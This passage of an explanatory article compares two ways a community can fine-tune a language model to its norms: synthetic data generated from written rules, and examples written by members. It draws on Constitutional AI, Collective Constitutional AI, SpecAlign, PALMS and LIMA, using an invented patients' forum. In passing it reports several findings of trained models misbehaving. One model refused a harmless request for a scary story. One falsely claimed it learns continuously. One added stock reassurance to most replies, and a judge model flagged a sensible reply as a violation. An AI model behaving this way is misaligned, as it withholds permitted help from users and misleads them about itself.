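# Fine-tuning a language model to a community's norms: data generated from rules or examples written by members

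## What are the two strategies, and what does the community contribute in each?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a comparatively small dataset to change how it behaves. Companies fine-tune models to make them follow instructions or refuse certain requests. A community, such as a patients' forum or a hobby group, can fine-tune a model to answer the way its members would want. It can get the training data for this in two main ways.

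Members can write a short list of rules, which are general statements of how the model should behave, and hand the list to a second language model. This generator model invents situations and writes answers that comply with the rules, often thousands of them. The result is rule-expanded data. Alternatively, members can write examples by hand, each consisting of a prompt and the response that the writer thinks right. A few hundred of these community-written examples is about what volunteers can manage. (Other routes exist. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) describes a method that infers norms from the replies a community already accepts, so that members write nothing new.)

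The question is which strategy yields a model that members recognise as following their norms, at what cost, and in which conditions.

### What training does to a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and the training program adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the error. The model learns to continue text well, but Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models* that this alone does not make it helpful or truthful.

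Fine-tuning on prompt-response examples follows much the same procedure with different training data. The program gives the model a prompt and adjusts the weights to make the example's response more probable. The model is shown a reason for the response only if the response includes one.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. In the older method, people rank several answers, a reward model learns to predict those rankings, and the language model is then trained using the reward model's scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model changes from its starting point. Either of the community's strategies can supply data for this stage, since a member or a generator model can write both responses.

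The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in the making of an open model family. Pretraining ran on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens selected mainly for code, mathematics and general knowledge. A community could use this stage to train on documents that describe the behaviour it wants. Fine-tuning and preference training came after that. The largest model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost some $2.75 million at rental prices, and about 47 of those days went on the stages before fine-tuning. No forum will repeat that work, so it will add to a finished model instead.

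Even the fine-tuning sets are large by a forum's standards. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a related model, was trained on 2,153,716 fine-tuning examples and 259,922 preference pairs, so 300 hand-written examples would be about one seven-thousandth of its fine-tuning set. A community may need far fewer examples, because it can start from a model that has already learned to hold a conversation, write code and follow general instructions from those two million. The PALMS study, an early attempt to shift a model's values by fine-tuning, used only 80.

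### A forum with 12 rules and 300 examples

The difference between the strategies is easier to see in an invented case, a peer-support forum for people with long-term illness that has 12 written rules and 300 examples written by its members. The texts quoted from the forum are also invented, but at least the number of rules is plausible. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) counted 42 rules across five Reddit communities for people recovering from opioid use, or about eight each.

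One of the forum's rules reads, "Never state or imply that a positive attitude cures an illness or slows it down. This applies in every thread and to everyone, including carers and visitors. Members may describe what their own outlook does for their own mood."

The forum would have reasons for such a rule. *The ethics of positive thinking in healthcare* describes support groups that press cancer patients to stay positive, and the stress this causes them. It also reports that David Spiegel, who had published prominent research in favour of group therapy for cancer, later concluded that a patient's emotional state does not influence survival. The forum would also have a reason for the rule's last sentence, because banning all talk of attitude would silence many members. *It's not all nice and fun*, a study of people who post about contested illnesses on YouTube and Instagram, found that they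 teach their followers to cultivate a "right mindset", for instance by noting each morning what is going well, but also insist that people should be open about the dark days.

One member wrote an example of the same norm. In the prompt, a newcomer writes: "My sister says I'd be better by now if I wasn't so negative. Three flares since March. Maybe she's right." The member responds: "She isn't, and I'm sorry she put that on you. Flares don't check your mood first. Three since March would wear anybody down. When my brother starts on this I tell him I'm not ill because I'm fed up, I'm fed up because I'm ill. Do you want help working out what to say to her, or did you just need a moan? Either's fine here."

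A good deal of this is absent from the rule. The tone is dry and warm at once, the words are those that patients use ("flares", "a moan"), and the newcomer gets something in place of the banned consolation, namely a sentence to use on a relative. The response also ends by asking whether advice is welcome before giving any. Suppose that none of the 12 rules mentions this habit, although every regular on the forum has it. It is then a tacit norm, one that members follow and recognise but have not written down. (The member also speaks of a brother. A model has none, so this part of the example is one that the forum may not want it to copy.)

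The rule, in turn, specifies things that the example leaves open. In *The Concept of Law*, the philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart (1961) compares a father who tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church with one who takes off his own hat and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The second boy cannot be sure what to copy, such as whether he may use his left hand or must put the hat under his seat. A model trained on the sister example could similarly infer that the norm is to side with patients against their families, or to end on a question. Nothing in the example indicates that the same answer is due when a doctor makes the sister's remark, or that a member who writes "my gratitude list keeps me sane" needs no correction. More examples would narrow the possibilities, but the rule states its scope and exception in three sentences.

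Hart thought that rules also leave gaps. A ban on vehicles in the park is clear about cars but unclear about roller skates. He argued that such gaps arise because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they want in cases they never imagined. The word "imply" leaves a gap of this kind in the forum's rule. It is unclear whether "stay strong, you'll beat this" implies that strength affects the outcome. If someone asks whether stress brings on flares, an honest answer about the evidence may come close to the forbidden claim. With rule-expanded data, the generator model writes the answers to such prompts and so fills the gap.

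### Fidelity and coverage

Fidelity is how closely the training data and the model trained on it match what members would say or approve. Coverage is the share of situations that come up in use for which the training data prepares the model.

The two terms come from general research on synthetic data, where the second is usually called diversity. In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) separately measured the share of generated samples that resemble real ones and the share of real samples that the generated ones cover. They give the example of a collection of cat pictures with many orange tabbies and many calicos. A generator that produces almost only convincing orange tabbies misrepresents the collection, even though its pictures are all realistic.

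The forum's data could have the same problem. Suppose the generator model writes 6,000 examples and members approve 95 percent of those they read, but nearly all 6,000 are about a newly diagnosed person who wants encouragement. If such posts make up a fifth of what people bring to the forum, fidelity is high but coverage is only about 20 percent. Hand-written examples can also have this problem, since volunteers who have been ill for twenty years may not think to write about the first week.

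Researchers have observed this split in text. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) compares ways to generate imitations of expert conversations about mathematics. One method, which paired a language model with reinforcement learning, reproduced only the dominant pattern. Its scores, inferred from the gains reported over it, were roughly 0.81 out of 1 for fidelity and 0.17 out of 1 for coverage. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, showed that the difference matters for training. They converted texts into points in a numerical space, where similar texts lie close together. Fidelity depends on how near each generated text is to its closest reference text. Diversity depends on how much the distance grows when the generated texts must match the whole reference set in the right proportions. They then built several sets of synthetic maths problems with similar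 fidelity but different diversity. Models fine-tuned on the more diverse sets tended to solve more test problems.

That last result gives a reason to expect that a model trained on narrow data will do badly outside that data's range, but it carries over to community norms only in part. Anyone can check the answer to a maths problem, and the scores measure similarity between texts. "A good attitude helps your mood" and "a good attitude helps your recovery" are very similar as texts, but the forum's rule allows the first and forbids the second. The metrics also have technical problems. *Position* (2025) ran sanity checks on the current fidelity and diversity metrics, and every metric failed many of them. A community would do better to take held-out cases (situations used only for testing) from what people really post and have members read the model's answers to them.

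Member judgement also matters because a reply can comply with a norm as worded and still be wrong for the community. Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, reply to posts from the opioid-recovery communities. They then used a judge model, a language model that scores outputs against the rules, to check the replies against a list of norms. It rated 60 percent of the replies as satisfying the norm "instill hope". Three of the researchers, who had clinical expertise in substance use, read 50 of the replies and found much of the reassurance clichéd or too optimistic, as in "Recovery is a journey, not a destination." Newer models may write better, and clinical experts are not the community's members. Still, a forum that uses a judge model to measure fidelity should worry that the model's ratings will differ from human judgement in this way.

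### Who decides what

Each strategy divides four decisions differently between people and models.

| Decision | Rule-expanded data | Community-written examples |
|---|---|---|
| Who words the norm | Members, or moderators on their behalf | Nobody has to; each writer applies it |
| Who imagines the situations | The generator model, under instructions from whoever runs it | The members who volunteer, largely from memory |
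| Who writes the answers | The generator model | The same members |
| Who checks the answers | Usually a judge model, perhaps with members reading a sample | Other members, if the forum organises it |

With examples, nobody has to word the norm, which can be an advantage. One argument for guiding AI systems by detailed example, set out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is that people can often agree on what to do in a particular case when they would not agree on the principle behind it. Two members who disagree about the word "imply" might both readily approve the reply to the newcomer. The advantage of rules is that members can read all 12 in five minutes, vote on them and amend them, which is hard to do with 300 examples. Existing communities tend to use both. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) notes that their disputes over cases help shape the rules, and that members return to cases when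 a rule turns out to be ambiguous.

The table leaves out the engineer, who writes the generator model's instructions, chooses how many examples each rule gets and how distressed the imagined posters are, and writes the guidance for members who produce examples. Early work on fine-tuning shows how much can depend on these choices. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. OpenAI's customers supplied many of the prompts. The contractors wrote other prompts, wrote example answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for a set of 33,000. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. OpenAI's researchers selected the contractors, wrote their instructions and decided that helpfulness to the user came first when aims conflicted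 in training. The contractors wrote the answers, but they were not a community that the model was meant to speak for.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which annotators label the data but a client or project manager often chooses the values. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) adds that annotators tend to put what they think the requester's norms are ahead of their own views. That evidence concerns paid workers under pressure, and members writing for their own forum have less reason to please anyone. Still, if an engineer gives them three sample answers to show the format, the next 300 they write may sound like the engineer. Writing the rules doesn't guarantee members control either. About 1,000 Americans contributed to the principles in Collective Constitutional AI,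 but by Peter and Devlin's account, Anthropic used only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models.

The four decisions can be divided among different contributors, as Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) did for legal advice in *Case Repositories*. The researchers collected 33 starting cases, many from a Reddit forum, and 20 legal experts named the facts that would change their judgement of a reply. GPT-4 then wrote variants of the cases by changing those facts, and the researchers planned to have members of the public judge possible responses and correct the variants. The researchers intended the collection as precedents for an AI system to consult and did not train a model on it, but a community preparing training data could divide the work in the same way.

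Checking is the decision a forum is most likely to hand over unintentionally, because it takes so many hours. If a member needs 20 minutes to write a good example, 300 examples take 100 hours, while twelve rules take a few meetings. But if the generator model then produces 6,000 examples and a member needs one minute to read each, reading them all also takes 100 hours, and the work is duller. Most forums would read a few dozen and leave the rest to a judge model, whose scores would then largely determine what counts as "implying" that attitude cures illness.

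## How does a short list of rules become thousands of training examples?

If an engineer asks a language model for 2,000 examples that follow 12 rules, most of them are likely to be easy and repetitive. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness of generating examples in one step. Engineers therefore divide the job into smaller tasks. The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers using short written principles and no human ratings of harm. Later versions add steps, and a forum could use eight in total.

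### The steps, worked for the forum

The first step is to split each rule into its parts. The forum's rule about attitude contains a ban, a scope that includes carers and visitors, and an exception for what members say about their own mood. If every example illustrated only the ban, the trained model might well correct a member for writing "my gratitude list keeps me sane". An engineer who plans 40 situations for this rule could give 20 to the ban, 10 to carers and visitors, and 10 to the exception.

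Next, the generator model makes up the situations, usually from seed examples that people have written to show the pattern. Bai and colleagues began with 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and a model then wrote another 140,335 of the same kind. For the forum, the generator might describe a husband who has read that optimism helps with lupus, or a member who credits a good scan to staying cheerful.

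The engineer then asks for each situation in several voices, such as those of a frightened newcomer, a carer, an angry member, a joker who has been ill for twenty years and somebody who types nine words without punctuation. With 12 rules, 40 situations per rule and five voices, the generator has 2,400 messages to answer. These cover only 480 situations, though, so if none of them raises the question of whether stress brings on flares, adding more voices won't fill that gap.

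The generator drafts a reply to each message with the relevant rule in its prompt. Suppose the husband writes, "I keep telling her to think positive because I read it helps with lupus. She just gets annoyed. How do I get through to her?" A first draft might read, "It's wonderful that you're supporting her. A positive mindset can make a real difference on this journey, so keep encouraging her gently."

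The engineer's program then prompts the generator to criticise the draft against the rule. A good critique would be that "make a real difference on this journey" implies an effect on the disease. The program passes the critique back and prompts the generator for a rewrite, such as: "I can see you want to help. Her outlook won't change what the lupus does, though, and 'think positive' can sound like blame for a bad week. Try asking her what makes a bad day easier."

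A judge model scores each rewritten reply, and the program discards those below a chosen score. If 60 percent pass, 1,440 of the 2,400 remain, an average of 120 per rule. But a rule against advertising might keep 190 of its 200 replies while the rule about attitude keeps 50, because "imply" is hard to judge. The dataset would have the fewest examples for one of the norms that most needs them. The engineer can generate more for that rule, but members should first read some of the rejected replies, since the judge model may be too strict and discarding good ones.

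Programs typically remove near-duplicates by measuring how similar the examples are and dropping any that are too close. SpecAlign, a system by Wang and colleagues, applies such a filter to the pool of earlier cases it uses as a source of ideas for new ones. A new case enters the pool only if its similarity to every existing case is 0.8 or less, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A forum would need to choose its own limit carefully, because the filter could delete one of two replies that differ only in whether they mention mood or recovery.

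The last step trains the model on only the husband's message and the final reply, leaving out the rule, the first draft and the critique. The forum wants a model that answers like this without the 12 rules in its prompt, so the model has to learn to produce the reply from the message alone. It is still unclear whether the model learns the norm this way or only some typical wording.

Generating the examples costs little. Wang and colleagues put the cost of one finished example in their more elaborate system at about 4 cents, not counting failed attempts. At that rate, 1,440 examples would cost about $55, but a member would need 24 hours to read them all at one a minute.

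### Critiques and comparisons in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues started with a model that earlier training had made helpful but not careful. In one of their examples, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. A program then prompts the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. Next, the program prompts it to remove such content, and the model writes a new reply that advises against hacking. The program ran this cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts, using one of 16 principles chosen at random each time, and produced about 731,000 revisions. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions and, to keep it useful, on ordinary helpful answers to 135,296 other prompts.

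They also tested which parts of the cycle mattered. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and the benefit of later ones was harder to see. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, but scores for helpfulness alone fell, so a forum that rewrites its examples many times may end up with safe but unhelpful replies. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them made little difference with the largest models. Current models probably write better critiques than those from 2022.

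The number of principles had no clear effect on harmlessness either, but this is unlikely to hold for a forum. Many of the 16 principles restated one general aim, so several could be removed without changing the guidance much. If a forum drops its rule about attitude, its other 11 rules may not cover attitude at all.

In the next stage, preference training, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another model received the conversation, one principle and both answers, labelled A and B. The probability it gave each letter of being the better choice became the training label, so an answer given 0.7 was labelled 0.7 rather than 1. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The researchers combined 182,831 such comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture and used its scores to train the final model.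 Here too, the principle is not included when the preference model scores an answer.

Crowdworkers judged the final model more harmless than one trained using human ratings of harm. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones, whereas the older ratings had probably rewarded evasion.

After too much of this training, the model began to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to provocative prompts. Members of a patients' forum would recognise the tone. Clinical experts found similar clichéd comfort in GPT-4's replies to people recovering from opioid use. Bai and colleagues got better answers after they reworded the principles to discourage overreaction. A forum could add a thirteenth rule to do the same, but only after members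 had read enough output to notice the pattern.

Harm is also easier for a model to judge than most community norms. Pretraining data includes many discussions of racism and burglary, and Bai and colleagues found that large language models could already identify harmful answers nearly as well as preference models trained on human ratings. Far less text exists about when a particular forum's regulars think advice is welcome. Bai and colleagues describe the preference stage as distilling language models' "interpretations of a set of principles", so if a model misinterprets a rule, the training data will reproduce the error.

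Anthropic's researchers chose the principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way. They suggested that a larger group of stakeholders should refine such principles in future.

### When the public supplies the principles

Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-governmental group that works on public input into AI. They recruited 1,002 adults as a representative sample of the United States by age, gender, income and geography (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After voting on 30 statements about how an AI should behave, they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements,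 seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

The researchers cut the statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, and demands that training on principles could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They chose among the rest using a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement that 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other accept scores 0.72. With 98 percent and 40 percent it scores 0.39, so a statement needs support from both groups to score well.

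The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They wanted the two documents to be comparable, and they thought their unmodified training procedure was more likely to succeed if the new constitution had a similar length and density of ideas. A forum that uses an existing pipeline could face the same pressure to fit its rules to the software.

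Next, they merged overlapping statements so that an idea proposed by several people would not count several times. They then rewrote every statement in the form "Choose the response that...", which the preference stage requires. The result was a Public constitution of 75 principles. Two or three researchers worked on each step independently and settled their differences by discussion. The wording changed, although they tried to change it as little as possible.

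| What participants wrote | The researchers' edited statement | The principle, after "Choose the response that" | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never sexually harass" | "The AI should never sexually harass users." | "is least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" | A flat ban became a comparison, and users' perception became the test |
| "The AI should show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion", merged with a statement about proven facts | "The AI should stick with facts over opinion" | "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion" | "Concern for all" dropped out |
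| "The AI should not have the ambition to rule or lead humans", merged with two others | "The AI should never control, rule or lead humans or try to do so" | "is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" | A statement about ambition became one about conduct |

The loss of "concern for all" did little damage here, because other principles also cover kindness. A forum with 12 rules might have no other rule that does. The switch from a ban to a comparison could do more harm. If both drafts imply that attitude cures illness, and the instruction is to choose the one that implies it least, the milder draft becomes the good example even though it breaks the rule. A forum could avoid this by having a judge model discard every pair in which both drafts break the rule.

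Huang and colleagues then trained a Public model on the new constitution and a Standard model on Anthropic's, keeping everything else identical, including the prompts. The Public model scored 72.3 percent on a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, and the Standard model scored 72.4 percent. On school mathematics problems, they scored 85.6 and 85.2 percent respectively. Changing the constitution therefore did not damage general ability.

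The models differed most clearly in social bias. The researchers used a benchmark that measures how much a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to settle the answer. The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and nationality. The drop was comparatively large for disability, and the Public constitution, unlike the Standard one, specifically asks for responses that accommodate disabled people. That principle may have contributed to the drop, but nobody retrained the model without it to check.

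Paid raters found the two models about equally helpful. The models' harm scores differed by 22 points, which was only just statistically significant. It is unclear which model did better on this measure, because the paper calls it "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in the results table.

In a survey-based test of political opinions, the Public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every American political group than the Standard model's were. The researchers think the model declined such questions more often because the public had asked for impartiality. Following people's rules can therefore make a model sound less like them, so a forum whose members want the model to talk as they do can't rely on rules about conduct to achieve that.

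None of these tests measures whether the Public model follows the Public constitution, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct way to measure this. They looked for signs in individual answers, and some are discouraging. One principle is to choose the response that is "least scary". When a user requested a very scary story about death, the Public model declined and the Standard model wrote one. Whoever proposed the principle may have been thinking of a menacing AI, not scary stories. Another principle is to choose responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model claimed that it was designed to learn continuously. The Standard model correctly replied that its knowledge came from its initial training. The principle appears to have rewarded talk about learning, since this kind of training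 could not make the model able to learn continuously.

The choice of prompts may have weakened the results. Both models trained on the same prompts, which were meant to draw out harmful answers and would rarely have raised questions of accessibility or clear explanation. Huang and colleagues suggest that prompts matched to the public's principles might have worked better. The forum's pipeline invents situations for each rule so that its prompts will match the rules.

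Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo on the project, claims that the method can serve specific communities, and CIP hopes that communities around the world will build on it. The experiment supports this only in part. It shows that statements from people outside Anthropic can go through the whole process and change how a model behaves. But 1,002 strangers tend to agree on broad principles such as "most friendly", and about half of the concepts in their constitution were already in Anthropic's. A forum needs the model to follow norms that most non-members would not think of. Its members should also judge the result, whereas Huang and colleagues recruited their raters separately through a crowdwork company.

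### Matching situations and answers to a specification

SpecAlign creates situations for particular rules. Wang and colleagues designed it in 2026 for companies that need to refit a model whenever their written specification changes. The rules they used come from a company. They attribute them to OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, but many entries in their full list closely match Anthropic's Standard constitution.

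In the first step, annotation, a language model labels each rule as encouraging or forbidding something and assigns it a theme, such as privacy or truthfulness. When people checked samples of these labels, they agreed with 97.6 percent of the encourage-or-forbid labels and 94.6 percent of the themes. Two people label the stage of a conversation at which each rule applies, from the assistant's basic purpose to a final check of the answer. Software also groups rules with similar meanings into families. The number of families is the square root of the number of rules, rounded down, so the forum's 12 rules would form three.

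The system then draws sets of 8 to 13 rules, each set serving as a complete specification. Every set must include at least one rule for each stage and a spread of themes and families. Because rules conflict, SpecAlign also ranks them, first by the stage at which they apply. Within a stage, it puts prohibitions before encouragements, rules with exceptions before those without, and detailed rules before vague ones. A forum's own set is already about this size, so it needs no sampling, but it still needs ranking. If one rule calls for comfort and another forbids false hope, members ought to decide which prevails, and they may well want an order different from SpecAlign's.

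To make preference pairs, one model writes requests that are likely to elicit answers that break the rules, and another model answers them. A judge model checks each answer. If an answer breaks a rule, it becomes the worse answer in a pair. The model to be trained then answers the same request with the rules in its prompt, and its answer becomes the better one. The pair does not include the rules. Because both answers respond to a realistic request and are often similar, training can focus on what separates an answer that breaks the rule from one that follows it. The forum could build such a pair from the husband's message, with the draft about a "positive mindset" as the worse answer and the rewrite as the better one.

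The training data depends heavily on the judge model, which is instructed to flag even subtle violations. In one published case, a user describes a clinic near collapse and a donor who offers money in return for priority care for one patient. The reply discusses medical need, transparency and other sources of funds. The judge model described it as ethical and safe but flagged it, because one rule asks for "big-picture thinking" about the user's long-term goals and the reply did not address these explicitly enough. A sensible reply therefore met the system's condition for a bad example. If a rule is as open to interpretation as the forum's ban on implying, a strict judge model could mark many acceptable replies as bad examples, and the trained model might stop discussing mood altogether.

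Wang and colleagues built ten specifications, each with 277 to 720 pairs, and trained three fairly small open models on each one separately. They also trained the models on about 4,000 general instruction-following examples. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored answers to new test cases on every rule, from 0 for a clear violation to 1 for full compliance. The mean score rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for gpt-oss-20b. Every model improved on every specification, by 0.02 to 0.23. A model trained only on the general examples did worse than one also trained on the pairs. The models did not generally become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

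A few hundred well-matched pairs were enough for a measurable gain, and more pairs did not reliably bring a larger one. The specification with 720 pairs produced gains of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.06 on the three models, while one with 466 pairs produced gains of 0.14, 0.05 and 0.13. The rules differed between specifications, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, but it gives a forum little reason to generate thousands of examples before trying hundreds.

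The researchers also tested the system without the interaction between models, without the pool of earlier cases, and without a feature that lets the two models swap roles. Each removal lowered the compliance score, but every reduced version still improved on the original model. A forum without an engineer who can build the full system could therefore still benefit from a simpler one.

The human checks were modest. Two doctoral students in computer science reviewed a sample of the compliance scores and agreed with about 97 percent of them, though people who see a score before they judge may be inclined to accept it. The students and a language model, GPT-5.2, also checked whether the better answer in finished pairs complied and the worse one did not. All three gave the same verdict on 93.7 percent of the pairs, but this figure measures only agreement, and Wang and colleagues do not report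 how many pairs the raters found correct. It is also unclear whether GPT-5.2 was independent. The paper describes it as separate from the judge models that helped to make the data, but the cost breakdown lists it as a judge model.

Two students can reasonably check replies against many company rules, because anyone can tell whether a refusal is one sentence long. But people who have lived with lupus for years are the ones to judge whether a reply to the husband would pass among them, and a compliance score from GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence of that.

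SpecAlign beat four other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Two used the same pairs with a different training algorithm, and the other two had models create data through self-play or debate. Wang and colleagues do not describe any baseline that used human-written examples of the rules, so the results cannot show whether 500 generated pairs would serve a community better than 300 examples from its members.

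## How much can a few hundred hand-written examples change a model?

A few hundred examples can change a model's tone, format and stance on broad questions, and researchers have done this with as few as 80. It is less clear whether so few examples can teach a model to judge difficult cases. The main experiments used texts that researchers wrote, commissioned or selected, so they provide only indirect evidence about teaching a model a community's own norms.

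### What 300 examples amount to in training

If the forum's 300 examples average 250 tokens each, counting prompt and response, the set has 75,000 tokens, about as long as a short novel. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 79 million times as many tokens.

For each batch of, say, 16 examples, the training program calculates how each weight would have to change to make each response slightly more probable, averages the results and adjusts the weights once. Three passes over 300 examples therefore give 300 × 3 ÷ 16, or about 56 updates. The engineer also sets the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each update. If it is too low, 56 updates will barely change the model, and if it is too high, the model may lose abilities it had before.

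The PALMS study changed a model's behavior with 40 updates, from two passes over 80 examples in batches of four, so 56 updates may be enough to matter.

### PALMS: 80 answers written to fit stated positions

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison tried to change how GPT-3 answered sensitive questions. Both worked at OpenAI, which had built the model.

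Before writing any examples, the two researchers chose eight categories, including health, relationships and terrorism, and drafted a position on each. On health, the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment, and should oppose non-conventional medicine as a scientific alternative to medical treatment. They drew these values from US law and international human rights law, which they call "the lens the authors felt able to model". OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), a post announcing the results, also names Western movements for equality as a source. The values were therefore chosen by two researchers rather than a community, and the post lists who should be consulted as an open question.

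The dataset had 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions were on broad topics such as history, science and government policy, for example "Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?" The other ten targeted categories where the model had done badly in early tests. For these ten, the researchers outlined answers based on the relevant positions, and a professional writer wrote them out in full. The writer answered the broad questions without outlines, and the researchers edited those answers where necessary to fit the positions. PALMS is therefore evidence that people can turn written rules into effective examples by hand, but it is weaker evidence about examples that members write from habit, when nobody has stated the norm.

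The writing guidelines called for an encyclopedic style, with no first person, anecdotes, contractions or colloquialisms. The forum member's reply about the sister breaks all four rules. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the samples herself, and the model's output was substandard, "equivalent in quality to the input samples". That result might discourage a forum of amateur writers, but it also suggests that a model picks up the style of its examples, and the forum wants a model that writes like its members.

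To check whether any well-written text would have the same effect, the researchers also trained control models on 100 neutral passages from books and Wikipedia, with a similar range of lengths. They then asked each model 40 new questions, five per category, and collected three answers to each question. Three raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position, without knowing which model had produced it. The largest model scored as follows in six of the categories.

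| Category | GPT-3 before training | After training on the 80 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Asked how to treat cancer, the original model rambled, recommended sugar and disparaged oncologists. The trained model advised seeing a doctor and named surgery, chemotherapy and radiation as possible treatments. Solaiman and Dennison report significantly better ratings in every category, though each average in the table is based on only 15 answers, and the gain on terrorism was small.

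The trained models also produced less toxic text than the originals according to an automatic scorer, and the control models fell in between. However, the control passages were not questions and answers, so part of the gain may have come from learning to answer a question directly, which GPT-3 did poorly before such training. A current chat model would already refer someone asking the cancer question to a doctor, so the same 80 examples would improve it less.

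The effect grew with model size, across eight sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). Fine-tuning hardly reduced general ability. On 18 tests, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its original score on 12, within two on five, and within three on the remaining test, adding six-digit numbers.

The fine-tuning also had unintended effects. The researchers prompted the models to describe various groups and counted the words that came up. For Muslims, the largest model's most common word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". One of the smaller models came to associate Jewish people with "Intelligence". A forum would miss changes like these if it tested the model only on its own 12 rules.

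PALMS does not establish how many examples it takes to teach a model a value. In pilot runs, punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question mostly stopped improving at around 60 samples, so the researchers planned for at least 70. But those are measures of form, and the researchers did not publish a similar curve for how closely answers followed the positions.

### LIMA: varied prompts and consistent answers

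In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how few examples could turn a pretrained model into a general assistant. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples: 750 from websites where people answer questions or write for one another, 200 they wrote themselves, and 50 from an existing dataset. Crowdworkers judged the model's answers to 300 prompts at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a same-sized model trained on 52,000 machine-generated examples.

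Zhou and colleagues then used a smaller model to test what makes a dataset effective, with ChatGPT grading the answers from 1 to 6. They compared 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on many subjects, with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange set, which was more varied, produced clearly better answers. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the score by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no noticeable difference.

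This is a reason for the forum to put covering many different situations ahead of collecting more examples. Forty replies to newcomers with tactless relatives would probably be less useful than 10 of those replies plus 30 on other subjects.

The result on quality applies less well to a forum, because Zhou and colleagues were looking for the style of a helpful AI assistant. Their filter removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters and answers in the first person. The reply about the sister would have failed both tests. They also avoided most Reddit answers because the popular ones tended to be humorous or trolling. So although most of the data came from online communities, they selected against much of what makes a community's voice distinctive. A forum needs its own definition of quality, and its members would have to do the filtering.

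### Why so little data can be enough

Zhou and colleagues explain their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, the forum's examples only have to make sympathy and dry humour more probable than other manners, because the pretraining text already contains a great deal of both.

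For years the hypothesis was too vague to test properly, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a way to measure it. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

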